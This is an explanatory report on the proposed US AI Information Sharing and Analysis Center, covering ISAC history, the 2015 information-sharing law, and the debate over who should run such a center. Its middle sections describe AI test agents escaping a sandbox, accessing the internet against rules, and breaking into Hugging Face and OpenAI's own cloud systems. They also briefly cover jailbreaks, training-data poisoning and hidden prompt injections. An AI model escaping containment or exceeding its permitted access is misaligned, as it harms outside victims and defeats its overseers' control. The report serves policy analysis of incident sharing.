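# The AI-ISAC: the US proposal for an AI security information sharing center

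## How information sharing and analysis centers work

The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) is a proposed US body that would share information about threats to AI security among operators of critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, banking, health care and other systems whose failure would seriously harm the country. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead it. The White House recommended the center in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its name and much of its design come from the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that individual industries have run since the late 1990s.

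An ISAC is a central hub where the owners and operators in one sector share data, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The AI version would give companies and agencies a formal channel for sharing threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports about AI systems.

### Origin and ownership

The model dates from 22 May 1998, when President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) and the White House explained it in a white paper, *The Clinton Administration's Policy on Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998). Private companies owned most of the networks that an enemy might attack, and Clinton preferred to persuade them rather than order them. According to the text in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives*, the government would use market incentives first and regulate only after "a material failure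 of the market."

PDD-63 provided for two channels, one run by the government and one for industry. The government's was the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center, which would assess threats and lead the response. An essay from the Hoover Institution calls it "a kind of super-ISAC run by the government." For the other channel, the Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs wrote in an abstract of the white paper that officials were to encourage a center that would gather and analyze private companies' information and send it both to industry and to the FBI's center. The abstract describes a single center, but industry built one for each sector. IT Law Wiki's *Information Sharing and Analysis Center* describes one per sector as the government's original request.

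The companies in a sector usually set up their ISAC as a nonprofit and govern it through a board of members. Membership is voluntary. Dues fund most centers and often rise with the size of the firm. However, the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments, long relied on federal money. An AI-ISAC led by DHS would therefore depart from the usual pattern of ownership.

An AI-ISAC's focus on a technology would be a smaller departure from precedent. In February 2015 President Obama told DHS to encourage the formation of information sharing and analysis organizations, a broader category than ISACs. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Private Sector Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2015), these could form around a sector, a region or "any other affinity," including a particular emerging threat. They could have public or private members and could be for-profit or nonprofit.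 The government could thus set up an AI-ISAC without waiting for Congress to create a new legal category.

The sector centers formed the National Council of ISACs in 2003. It has more than twenty members, including the IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, which objects to a separate body for AI. The council holds regular meetings, passes warnings between the centers and helps them coordinate during large incidents, but it has no authority over them. Any new center meant to pass warnings across sectors would overlap with the council's work.

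### The path of one report

Financial firms founded the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC) in 1999, and it works much as other ISACs do. For example, security staff at a member bank might notice a computer in the accounts department sending data to an unfamiliar web address at night. They might then trace the traffic to an email attachment that installed a password-stealing program.

The staff now hold several *indicators*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives the government's working definition of an indicator as a "technical artifact or observable" suggesting that an attack is imminent or under way, or that a compromise may already have happened. Here the indicators are the web address, the email's sender and the program's hash, a short string computed from the file that identifies it. The bank removes personal details unrelated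 to the attack and submits the rest through the center's member portal. The bank's software can also send indicators automatically, in a standard format that other members' computers can read.

Analysts at the center check the submission. A malicious web address may share a server with hundreds of legitimate businesses, and a careless alert would lead members to block them all. The analysts compare the indicators with earlier reports and add what they know about the attackers. They also remove the bank's name and any detail that would identify it, unless the bank agrees to be named.

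The alert then carries a label that the bank, as the source, chooses from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of sharing rules maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. Under TLP:RED, only the individual recipients may see the information. TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets them share it with colleagues who need it, and TLP:AMBER extends this to their organization's clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing with the wider security community but not on public channels, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The labels are a convention that a center enforces mainly through its membership agreement. They may also have some legal weight, since the U.S. Code makes a private recipient's use of shared threat information subject to any lawful restriction the sender placed on it.

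Other members act on the alert, often within minutes. Their filters block the web address, and their staff search months of logs for the hash. If a second bank finds the program, it reports back, and the analysts update the alert.

The government may also receive the report. DHS runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a service whose server sends indicators directly to participants' security equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of these indicators come from government agencies, and companies may let their sector's organization submit indicators for them.

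This last step can fail. In May 2000, a financial-sector sharing organization learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), an article by Spencer Michaels, Janet Egan and Michael Daniel for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The virus went on to reach an estimated 10 percent of all internet-connected devices. The article blames fear of legal consequences but gives no evidence of why the organization did not alert the agencies directly. A simpler reading is that the organization put its members first because it was built to serve them.

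### Why companies keep quiet, and what the 2015 Act changes

All of this depends on the first bank's willingness to share information, and its lawyers may advise against it. Cadwalader's *President Obama Signs Cybersecurity Act of 2015 to Encourage Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a law firm's summary, lists the obstacles before Congress acted: release through public records requests, the privacy rights of people whose details appear in the data, antitrust law, and the risk that regulators would use a company's own report against it. Other obstacles include shareholder lawsuits, the exposure of secrets to competitors, and embarrassment.

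Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). Many writers call it "CISA 2015," which can be confused with CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in DHS. The table pairs the main fears with the Act's provisions.

| Fear | Under the 2015 Act | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss it if the company followed the Act | Customers can still sue over the breach itself |
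| An antitrust case over contact between competitors | Exchanging threat information for cybersecurity purposes breaks no antitrust law | Talk about anything else has no cover |
| Punishment by a regulator | Governments may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement | The information may inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Public records requests | Agencies must withhold the information and have no discretion to release it | Very little |
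| Loss of trade secrets | Giving information to the government waives no legal protection | Fellow members still see what the company sends them |
| Damage to reputation | No provision | Anonymity and trust in the center |

The protection from lawsuits is broad. Under the U.S. Code, "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" over sharing that follows the Act's rules. DHS operates the process through which the government receives electronic reports under the Act, and companies that use this process have the strongest protection. The president may designate a second agency, other than the Defense Department, to run such a process, but must certify the need to Congress at least 30 days beforehand. A company that sends a finding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced AI models, cannot assume it has the same protection.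 This is a practical argument for a center that passes reports to DHS, whoever runs the center.

Federal agencies may, however, use the information companies share to investigate certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Sharing also doesn't entitle a company to receive anything in return. The Act covers only threat information. DHS has a separate framework, ANCHOR-CI, for policy talks between industry and government.

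### Does the Act reach findings about AI?

The 2015 Act does not specifically mention AI, so how it applies to AI depends on its general definitions, now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). The Act protects two kinds of information. A *cyber threat indicator* is information necessary to describe or identify threats and related details, such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, hostile probing of a network or the harm from an incident. A *defensive measure* is a technique or tool that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability.

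A *cybersecurity threat* is an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service does not count as a threat. A *security control* is a safeguard against an unauthorized effort of this kind.

A training set is poisoned when someone plants examples in it that teach a model a hidden fault. If an intruder broke into a developer's storage and altered the files, the Act plainly applies, because the intruder made an unauthorized change to stored information. The Act less clearly applies when an attacker uses the easier method of publishing poisoned examples on ordinary websites and waiting for the developer to collect them, because this involves no break-in. A lawyer could argue that the Act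 still applies because the attacker aimed to corrupt the finished model, which is software on an information system, and that the hidden fault is a vulnerability. That is a good argument, but the statute doesn't mention AI, so a company would have to rely on it without explicit support in the text. Bad data that no attacker planted would qualify only if the resulting fault could help someone defeat a security control.

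The Act is harder to apply to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. If a jailbreak makes a customer-service model reveal other customers' records, the Act covers it, because the refusal protected confidential information and the jailbreak is a method of defeating a security control. Another jailbreak might produce instructions for making a poison. In that case the refusal protected people outside the system, and the system itself is unharmed. On a plain reading, this jailbreak falls outside the Act's definitions, and for the Act's purposes the user may have done nothing more than break the terms of service.

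The law can still cover the same jailbreak when someone uses it for hacking. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. The group's method of getting past the model's refusals was part of an attack on other organizations' computers, so a company could reasonably share it as an attribute of that threat. The definition of a threat also doesn't require a human to carry out the attack. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the intrusion looked to the victim much like any other.

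One clause in the definition of indicators is dated. It covers methods of tricking "a user with legitimate access" into unwittingly helping an attacker, such as deceptive emails. Attackers now also hide instructions in web pages so that an AI agent with access to a company's files will read and obey them. It is unclear whether an agent counts as a "user", although other parts of the definition would probably cover this method.

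Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that there is a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI." He still wants Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which a rival queries a model at scale and trains a competing system on the answers. The signs of distillation are odd query patterns and coordinated accounts, which may be little more than customers breaking their contracts. In the CNAS article, he and his co-authors add that the DHS guidance on the Act, as updated in November 2025, does not mention AI, and they argue that such uncertainty discourages sharing. They name no company that withheld an AI finding for this reason, though a cautious legal department could plausibly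 do so.

### The lapse and the short extensions

Since autumn 2025, companies have also been unsure whether the Act would stay in force. It expired on 30 September 2025. The bill that ended a government shutdown revived it on 12 November, through 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* The Act then lapsed again until 3 February, when President Trump signed a spending law that extended it to 30 September 2026. The extension applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. It therefore protected companies that had kept sharing information during the gaps, though they could not have counted on this at the time.

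The third extension came before the deadline but added only about ten weeks. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the new expiration date as 11 December, and *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026) identifies the extending statute as Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September.

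Few in Congress oppose the Act itself. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include an amendment against government pressure on social media companies. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has two bills that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035. The House homeland security committee unanimously approved another bill to renew it through 2035, but none of the three has become law.

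It is unclear how much damage the uncertainty has done. One congressional staffer predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent, a guess that the CNAS article repeats. Yet Daniel, who co-wrote that article, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. These statements are compatible because the staffer was talking about full expiry and Daniel was talking mostly about the period of short extensions. Daniel did suspect that the Act's uncertain status had kept new organizations from starting to share. Unlike established centers, an AI-ISAC would start without existing contracts and habits to fall back on.

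On 6 December 2026, the 2015 Act was still in force but due to expire on 11 December. Lawmakers also had to pass a government funding bill by then, KFBK News Radio reported that day in *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, and 35 business groups had asked negotiators to keep that provision, but the Senate version had no equivalent, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Another stopgap funding bill was the more likely route to an extension. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quotes a senator who expected one to last until February or March. Congress would have to include a new expiry date for the Act in that bill, because extending the government's funding does not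 by itself extend the Act.

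## What the AI Action Plan proposed and why

The federal proposal for an AI-ISAC is a single sentence in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025. Three of President Trump's advisers signed the plan: Michael Kratsios on science and technology, David Sacks on AI, and Marco Rubio on national security. Most of the plan concerns how the United States can stay ahead of other countries in AI. The sentence on the center appears in a short passage about the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

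### The sentence and its gaps

The White House's AI Action Plan proposed a center "led by DHS". The sentence proposing it doesn't mention CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, although a CISA official later spoke publicly for the project.

DHS would work "in collaboration with" CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. CAISI would bring knowledge of the models. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House assigned it to test advanced American models for cyber risks and foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system). The quoted sentence doesn't divide the center's work among the three bodies.

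The center's purpose is "to promote the sharing of AI-security threat information and intelligence across U ...", so that a bank could learn of a threat discovered by a hospital. DHS could "promote" sharing by running a full center with its own analysts, or by helping existing ISACs exchange the information they already have.

The plan's sentence on the center doesn't specify who its members would be. It mentions infrastructure sectors but not the companies that build AI, although Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, described the project in February 2026 as a center "for the AI industry". The sentence doesn't specify a legal form either, and its wording would allow a government office, a nonprofit under contract to DHS or a body owned by its members.

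The plan proposed no new spending on this work, according to CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that layoffs at CISA could make a new center harder to manage. The sentence proposing the center has no deadline either, though Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That would have meant July 2026 at the latest. The White House also did not define "AI-security threat information", which the center is supposed to share.

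The plan is not a law. The White House said its aim was to "articulate policy recommendations", and *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the main proposals "just that — proposals". Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out other parts of the plan, on data center permits, AI exports and ideological bias in the government's AI, but none of them set up the AI-ISAC. The AGORA database entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan as "enacted", which could mislead readers, but also notes that it applies mainly to the government. The plan does not require any company to join or report to an AI-ISAC, and DHS could abandon the idea without breaking any law.

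### The case for the center

The White House first argued that AI is getting better at writing software, which helps both attackers and defenders. Infrastructure owners need strong defenses, but many have little money. AI tools could help them keep up with new threats.

However, each AI tool is also a new target. A water company that buys AI to monitor its network must consider whether someone has tampered with the AI. The White House therefore wanted AI in safety-critical uses to detect changes in its own performance and warn of possible attacks. It did not explain how this leads to a sharing center, but one would be useful because many operators buy the same few models, so a problem that one operator notices may affect the others.

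CyberScoop objected that the plan did not explain how poorer utilities would pay for AI defenses, which in July 2025 still needed a lot of human expertise. The point about expertise is now weaker, because in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face used AI to detect an intrusion and then reconstruct it in hours rather than days. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own computers and specialists, so its success doesn't show how a small utility would pay for such defenses.

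### Companion measures

Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, complained to CyberScoop that the plan had sections for innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy but no "dedicated pillar for security and trust". The plan instead scatters its security measures among several agencies, and the AI-ISAC would have to work alongside the other measures.

| Measure | Lead | Task |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and ONCD | Pass threat information between infrastructure sectors |
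| Guidance for companies | DHS | Explain how to fix AI-specific vulnerabilities and respond to threats |
| Sharing of AI vulnerabilities that federal agencies know about | No lead | Send them to companies, using existing channels where possible |
| Secure-by-design AI | Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Improve military AI frameworks and write a standard for intelligence agencies |
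| AI in incident response standards | National Institute of Standards and Technology, including CAISI | Work with industry to prepare response teams for failures and attacks involving AI |
| AI in CISA's incident response playbooks | No lead | Make federal security chiefs consult AI and privacy officials during an incident |

The secure-by-design work is meant to prevent weaknesses before an AI system goes into use, and the playbooks are for agencies to follow after something goes wrong. The AI-ISAC's distinctive role would be to share new information among companies in different sectors. DHS guidance would be more general and change more slowly.

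The division of responsibilities is least clear for vulnerabilities. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a model that hospitals and banks use, DHS could issue guidance, the agencies could use their existing channels, or the AI-ISAC could send an alert. In another recommendation, the White House told DHS, the Defense Department and the intelligence director's office to encourage the sharing of AI vulnerabilities under an executive order of June 2025. CISA (2025) had also released a playbook in January 2025 for the voluntary sharing of information about AI threats among agencies, companies and foreign partners. Without a clear remit, a new center could become one more place to report the same flaw.

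### Three kinds of threat

The undefined phrase "AI-security threat information" could cover three problems. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as corrupting the training data for a water company's monitoring software so that the software overlooks contamination.

Attackers can also use AI against a target that has no AI of its own. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did most of the attackers' work. Finally, an AI agent can attack an outside system while pursuing a task, without anyone telling it to break in. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026.

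The plan's wording best fits a center focused on attacks against AI systems. The recommendation directly follows a paragraph about threats to AI in use, such as data poisoning and inputs that fool a model, and CSET read the center's purpose this way. But the same passage opens with AI as a tool for attackers, so it is also reasonable to read the center's purpose as including attacks that use AI, and reporters have often done so. CyberScoop wrote of "AI-related threats" and Nextgov of AI-linked ones. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help with sophisticated phishing and autonomous malware as well as flaws in AI models.

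Officials' concerns have widened too. Trump's AI task force met on 12 November 2026 to discuss how critical sectors could report AI-powered attacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). It also discussed national standards for how AI developers would report safety incidents. Because the meeting was about reporting in general, it is better evidence of officials' current concerns than of how they interpret the plan.

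The scope matters because different companies hold information about different incidents. A utility may notice that its own AI is behaving strangely. When criminals use a commercial model to attack a bank, the bank sees the intrusion, while the model's developer may see the suspicious account. If an agent escapes during a test, its developer may be the only one who can identify it, and warning others means admitting its own failure.

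### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents running on these models looked for solutions to the test, inferred that Hugging Face might host them, and broke into part of its systems.

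The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's 26 August technical report. The 28 July entry comes from Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of forbidden internet access |
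| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to a test but advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that someone or something had taken control of software in its test environment, and took the software offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the vulnerability |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had detected "earlier this week" and reported to law enforcement; it did not know which model was responsible |
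| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed OpenAI unexpected model behavior, but OpenAI did not yet connect it to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence of the connection and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role |
| 28 July | OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts at four services and that it would notify the services' owners |

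Forlini dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents were already using outside services to prepare. OpenAI dates the intrusion into Hugging Face itself to 11 July.

### What a working center could have changed

No AI-ISAC existed in July 2026, so there is no direct evidence of what one would have changed. A report from OpenAI on 27 June would have come two weeks before the break-in. But the staff saw no need to stop the test, so they probably wouldn't have thought to warn other companies about it.

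A better opportunity came on 6 July, when OpenAI contacted JFrog. OpenAI could also have told the center that a serious compromise linked to AI agents had occurred in its test environment, and suggested temporary precautions. The center could have sent a restricted alert to other AI developers, infrastructure operators that used the same software, and platforms such as Hugging Face. They would have had the warning five days before the break-in and fifteen days before OpenAI's public disclosure.

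Even so, the alert would probably not have prevented the attack. The agents later escaped through a separate vulnerability that was still unknown, and OpenAI did not yet know they would attack Hugging Face. At best, Hugging Face might have watched its systems more closely over the weekend of 11 and 12 July. It has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

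The center could have been more useful once Hugging Face detected the intrusion. By 20 July, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had also found. If Hugging Face already had these clues on 16 July, which is uncertain, the center could have asked AI developers to check their own records for them. OpenAI might then have found the connection on 17 July, three days sooner. The two companies were in contact that day, but OpenAI was asking only as a worried customer.

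During those three days, agents in OpenAI's tests were still breaking through its controls. On 19 July they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems (also covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If OpenAI had found the connection on 17 July, it might have stopped the tests before this happened.

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that the attacker was operating partly from public online services. If Hugging Face had known which ones, the center could have warned them that day, twelve days before OpenAI said it would notify the owners.

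The center would have saved less time for banks and power companies, its intended audience, because Hugging Face published its main lessons on 16 July. One lesson was that safety rules had blocked commercial AI models from analyzing the attack data, so Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model on its own computers. The center could still have passed this lesson to utilities whose staff don't read an AI company's blog.

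All this assumes that OpenAI and Hugging Face would have been members, which the plan's wording doesn't settle, and that they would have chosen to report. OpenAI would have had to implicate itself in an intrusion that Hugging Face had reported to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Other AI companies later disclosed similar escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and Constantin reports that in some cases independent researchers found them first. A center could pass on a company's warning quickly, but companies would also need a reason to report their own failures early.

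## Whether AI needs its own center, and who should run it

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing center, supports the aim of the AI-ISAC but opposes creating it. Its response to the AI Action Plan, *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. They also use phishing, custom malware and programs already installed on the victim's computers, and none of these methods has its own ISAC. A sector's center is supposed to look at every threat its members face and advise them on which to tackle first.

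The IT-ISAC added that existing centers already deal with AI threats. Its members discuss them in its technical committee and special interest groups. Other centers monitor AI threats for their sectors and adapt their advice to their members' needs, and the National Council of ISACs connects them. If federal agencies hold intelligence about AI threats, the IT-ISAC said, "there is nothing that prevents them from sharing this today."

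The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center could compete with it for members and government attention. But its last point is hard to answer, because the White House's plan included no example of a warning that failed to reach the right people for lack of an AI center.

The comparison with phishing is less convincing because phishing is only a method of attack. The IT-ISAC similarly discussed AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, but did not cover attacks on AI models or break-ins by escaped agents.

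### What AI developers know

Sector centers collect reports mainly from their own members, so a health care center learns what hospitals have noticed. The developer of the hospitals' AI model may know more but isn't necessarily a member.

AI companies have commercial reasons to protect themselves, but *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), points out that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". Many sectors rely on the same few models. This doesn't by itself require a new body, because the National Council could pass warnings between the sectors' centers, but the council can only pass on warnings that at least one center has received.

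The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published an early endorsement of the AI-ISAC. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Tews (2025) welcomed it as a common channel for government and industry to exchange threat intelligence, vulnerability alerts and advice on fixes. She did not consider whether the existing centers could provide that channel, so her article supports sharing this information more than it supports creating a new center.

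Some AI developers already work with infrastructure operators through other bodies. In September 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). State and local governments will use OpenAI's technology to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The pilot shows that a developer can work with an existing center, but its stated purpose is to test defensive tools rather than to collect warnings about OpenAI's own models. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse launched in July 2026, meets another part of the need by bringing developers and operators together to address software vulnerabilities.

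Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an "AI threat fusion center" to connect the government with the leading AI companies. Cybersecurity already has channels for unclassified information, she wrote, but no comparable channel exists for the misuse of AI in biology, where much of the relevant intelligence is secret. She also cited proposals from three think tanks:

- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for information about AI risks.
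- Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with developers.
- The Center for a New American Security wants more information sharing with the AI industry.

As Hersman describes them, these proposals are about exchanges between the government and AI companies. The AI-ISAC is meant to connect infrastructure operators with one another, so the proposals only partly support it.

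Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave another reason for the center in February 2026. He said at an industry event covered by Cybersecurity Dive that the government wanted to get it right so that the AI industry would not later feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". Andersen was trying to prevent a future industry group from duplicating the government's center, but his remark doesn't answer the IT-ISAC's complaint that the government's center would itself duplicate existing ones.

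The evidence so far makes a good case for connecting AI developers to the existing centers, but a weaker case for creating a new organization. The IT-ISAC could provide this connection if the main developers took part and let it pass their warnings to other sectors. A separate center would be easier to justify if the developers refused, or if the new center also handled escaped agents and biological misuse, which are far outside a sector center's usual work.

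### AI as a critical infrastructure sector

In its August 2026 report, ARI urged the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The country has 16 such sectors. The proposed sector would include models, data centers, specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give the industry a lead federal agency to work with companies on security standards and identify the companies whose failure would do the most harm. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share their findings where the law allows. Designated sectors also get services such as incident response and real-time threat intelligence, often for free, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026).

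ARI also expects designation to bring AI companies under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires companies to report serious incidents to CISA. This requirement could matter more than the AI-ISAC, which would be voluntary. But in February 2026 CISA was still preparing the regulation needed to put it into effect. Because the law concerns incidents that a company itself suffers, it may not cover harm that a developer's agent does to someone else. And a report to CISA helps other companies only if CISA passes on the warning.

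Designating AI as a sector would weaken the IT-ISAC's objection, because an AI center would then serve a recognized sector, as other ISACs do. But in 2024 President Biden declined to add two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, which CISA had proposed evaluating. According to ARI, officials said that space was already part of "many different sectors" and that the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough to merit a new sector."

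ARI argues that AI is different because it has unusual vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data and the theft of model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), and because no existing regulator adequately covers its risks. This is a better answer to the objection about the bioeconomy than to the one about space. ARI itself describes AI being used in government, defense, finance, energy and information technology, so officials could reject an AI sector for the reason they gave about space.

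The case for making someone in government responsible is stronger. Data centers have no critical infrastructure designation, so no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to them or leading the response to an attack, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that he expects the government eventually to treat the most advanced models as critical infrastructure, perhaps within the existing information technology sector. If so, the IT-ISAC would be a natural group for their developers to join.

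### A center run by its members

If the government creates an AI-ISAC, it must also decide how much control DHS should have. The IT-ISAC, for example, is run by its members. This helps with trust, because companies can agree on who may join, what to share and what to send to the government. It also protects the center from sudden changes in federal budgets.

AI developers would find it harder to build this trust. A bank can report an intrusion anonymously because many other banks could have suffered the same one. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so the others could often guess which one made a report. A report about an escaped agent might also reveal to direct competitors what an unreleased model can do.

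Members may also put themselves first, as the financial sector's organization appears to have done with the ILOVEYOU virus. A center run only by AI developers might warn other developers quickly but keep hospitals and utilities waiting, so the operators of those services would need a share in running it.

### The risk of relying on federal money

The MS-ISAC's members include public utilities and public hospitals. It began receiving federal money in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and for years its members paid nothing.

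On 6 March 2025 the federal government canceled funding for ten categories of the center's work, including threat analysis and incident response. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit separate from CISA, temporarily paid for these services itself, according to CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Federal money still covered some services, such as network monitoring, until the agreement with CISA ended on 30 September 2025. CISA called this the agreement's "planned end" and said it would support state and local governments directly with grants, free tools and expertise.

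The MS-ISAC then required members to pay. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the lowest fee, for organizations with annual budgets under $25 million, was to rise to $1,495 a year after the federal money ended. Membership fell about 70 percent, from 18,574 on the day the center lost its funding to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, according to the publication's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding*.

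Much, but not all, of the fall in membership was due to money. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure cut off nearly 500 local organizations. Kentucky left because it decided that membership was not "an effective return on investment." The center has also begun to remove organizations, some of which used few of its services, so the fall in membership probably overstates the loss of active users.

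The center's intelligence has declined less than its membership. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the center still collects data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, with only slight declines. In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, CIS rates the overall effect on its threat intelligence as minimal, though it has an interest in reassuring customers. But fewer organizations now receive the full service. Under the fee rules, nonmembers get some finished threat reports about two weeks after members do. In February 2026 a CIS official described a free program that would give nonmembers access to the center's data, though CIS was still working out the details.

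The center may regain some federal money. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, unveiled a bill to restore its funding (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*). StateScoop reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had let governments use federal cybersecurity grants to buy individual services from the center, but not membership. An undated CIS announcement, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says the grants can now pay for membership too. If so, the center can again receive federal money, but only from governments that choose to spend their grants on it.

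CIS also ran a center for election offices, which closed after losing its federal funding and its agreement with the government in February 2025. DHS officials said it was free to continue, but StateScoop reported that many states may not accept election help from a group without such an agreement. A center that loses federal backing can therefore lose users as well as income.

The leading AI developers could afford membership fees far more easily than a small county can, so an AI-ISAC would not need to depend as heavily on federal money. But many of the organizations the AI-ISAC is meant to warn have the same financial problems as the MS-ISAC's former members. The MS-ISAC's loss of members also weakens the case for relying on existing centers, because its warnings would now reach far fewer local governments and public utilities directly.

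### CISA's own channels

DHS could also collect and distribute the information itself. Automated Indicator Sharing, the free service CISA created in 2016, shows how difficult this can be. The figures below come from the DHS inspector general's 2025 audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. The items shared are threat indicators and defensive measures.

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
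|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of items shared depended heavily on a few contributors. It fell sharply in 2022 after a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million items stopped participating. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports a 93 percent drop from 2020 to 2022. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection.

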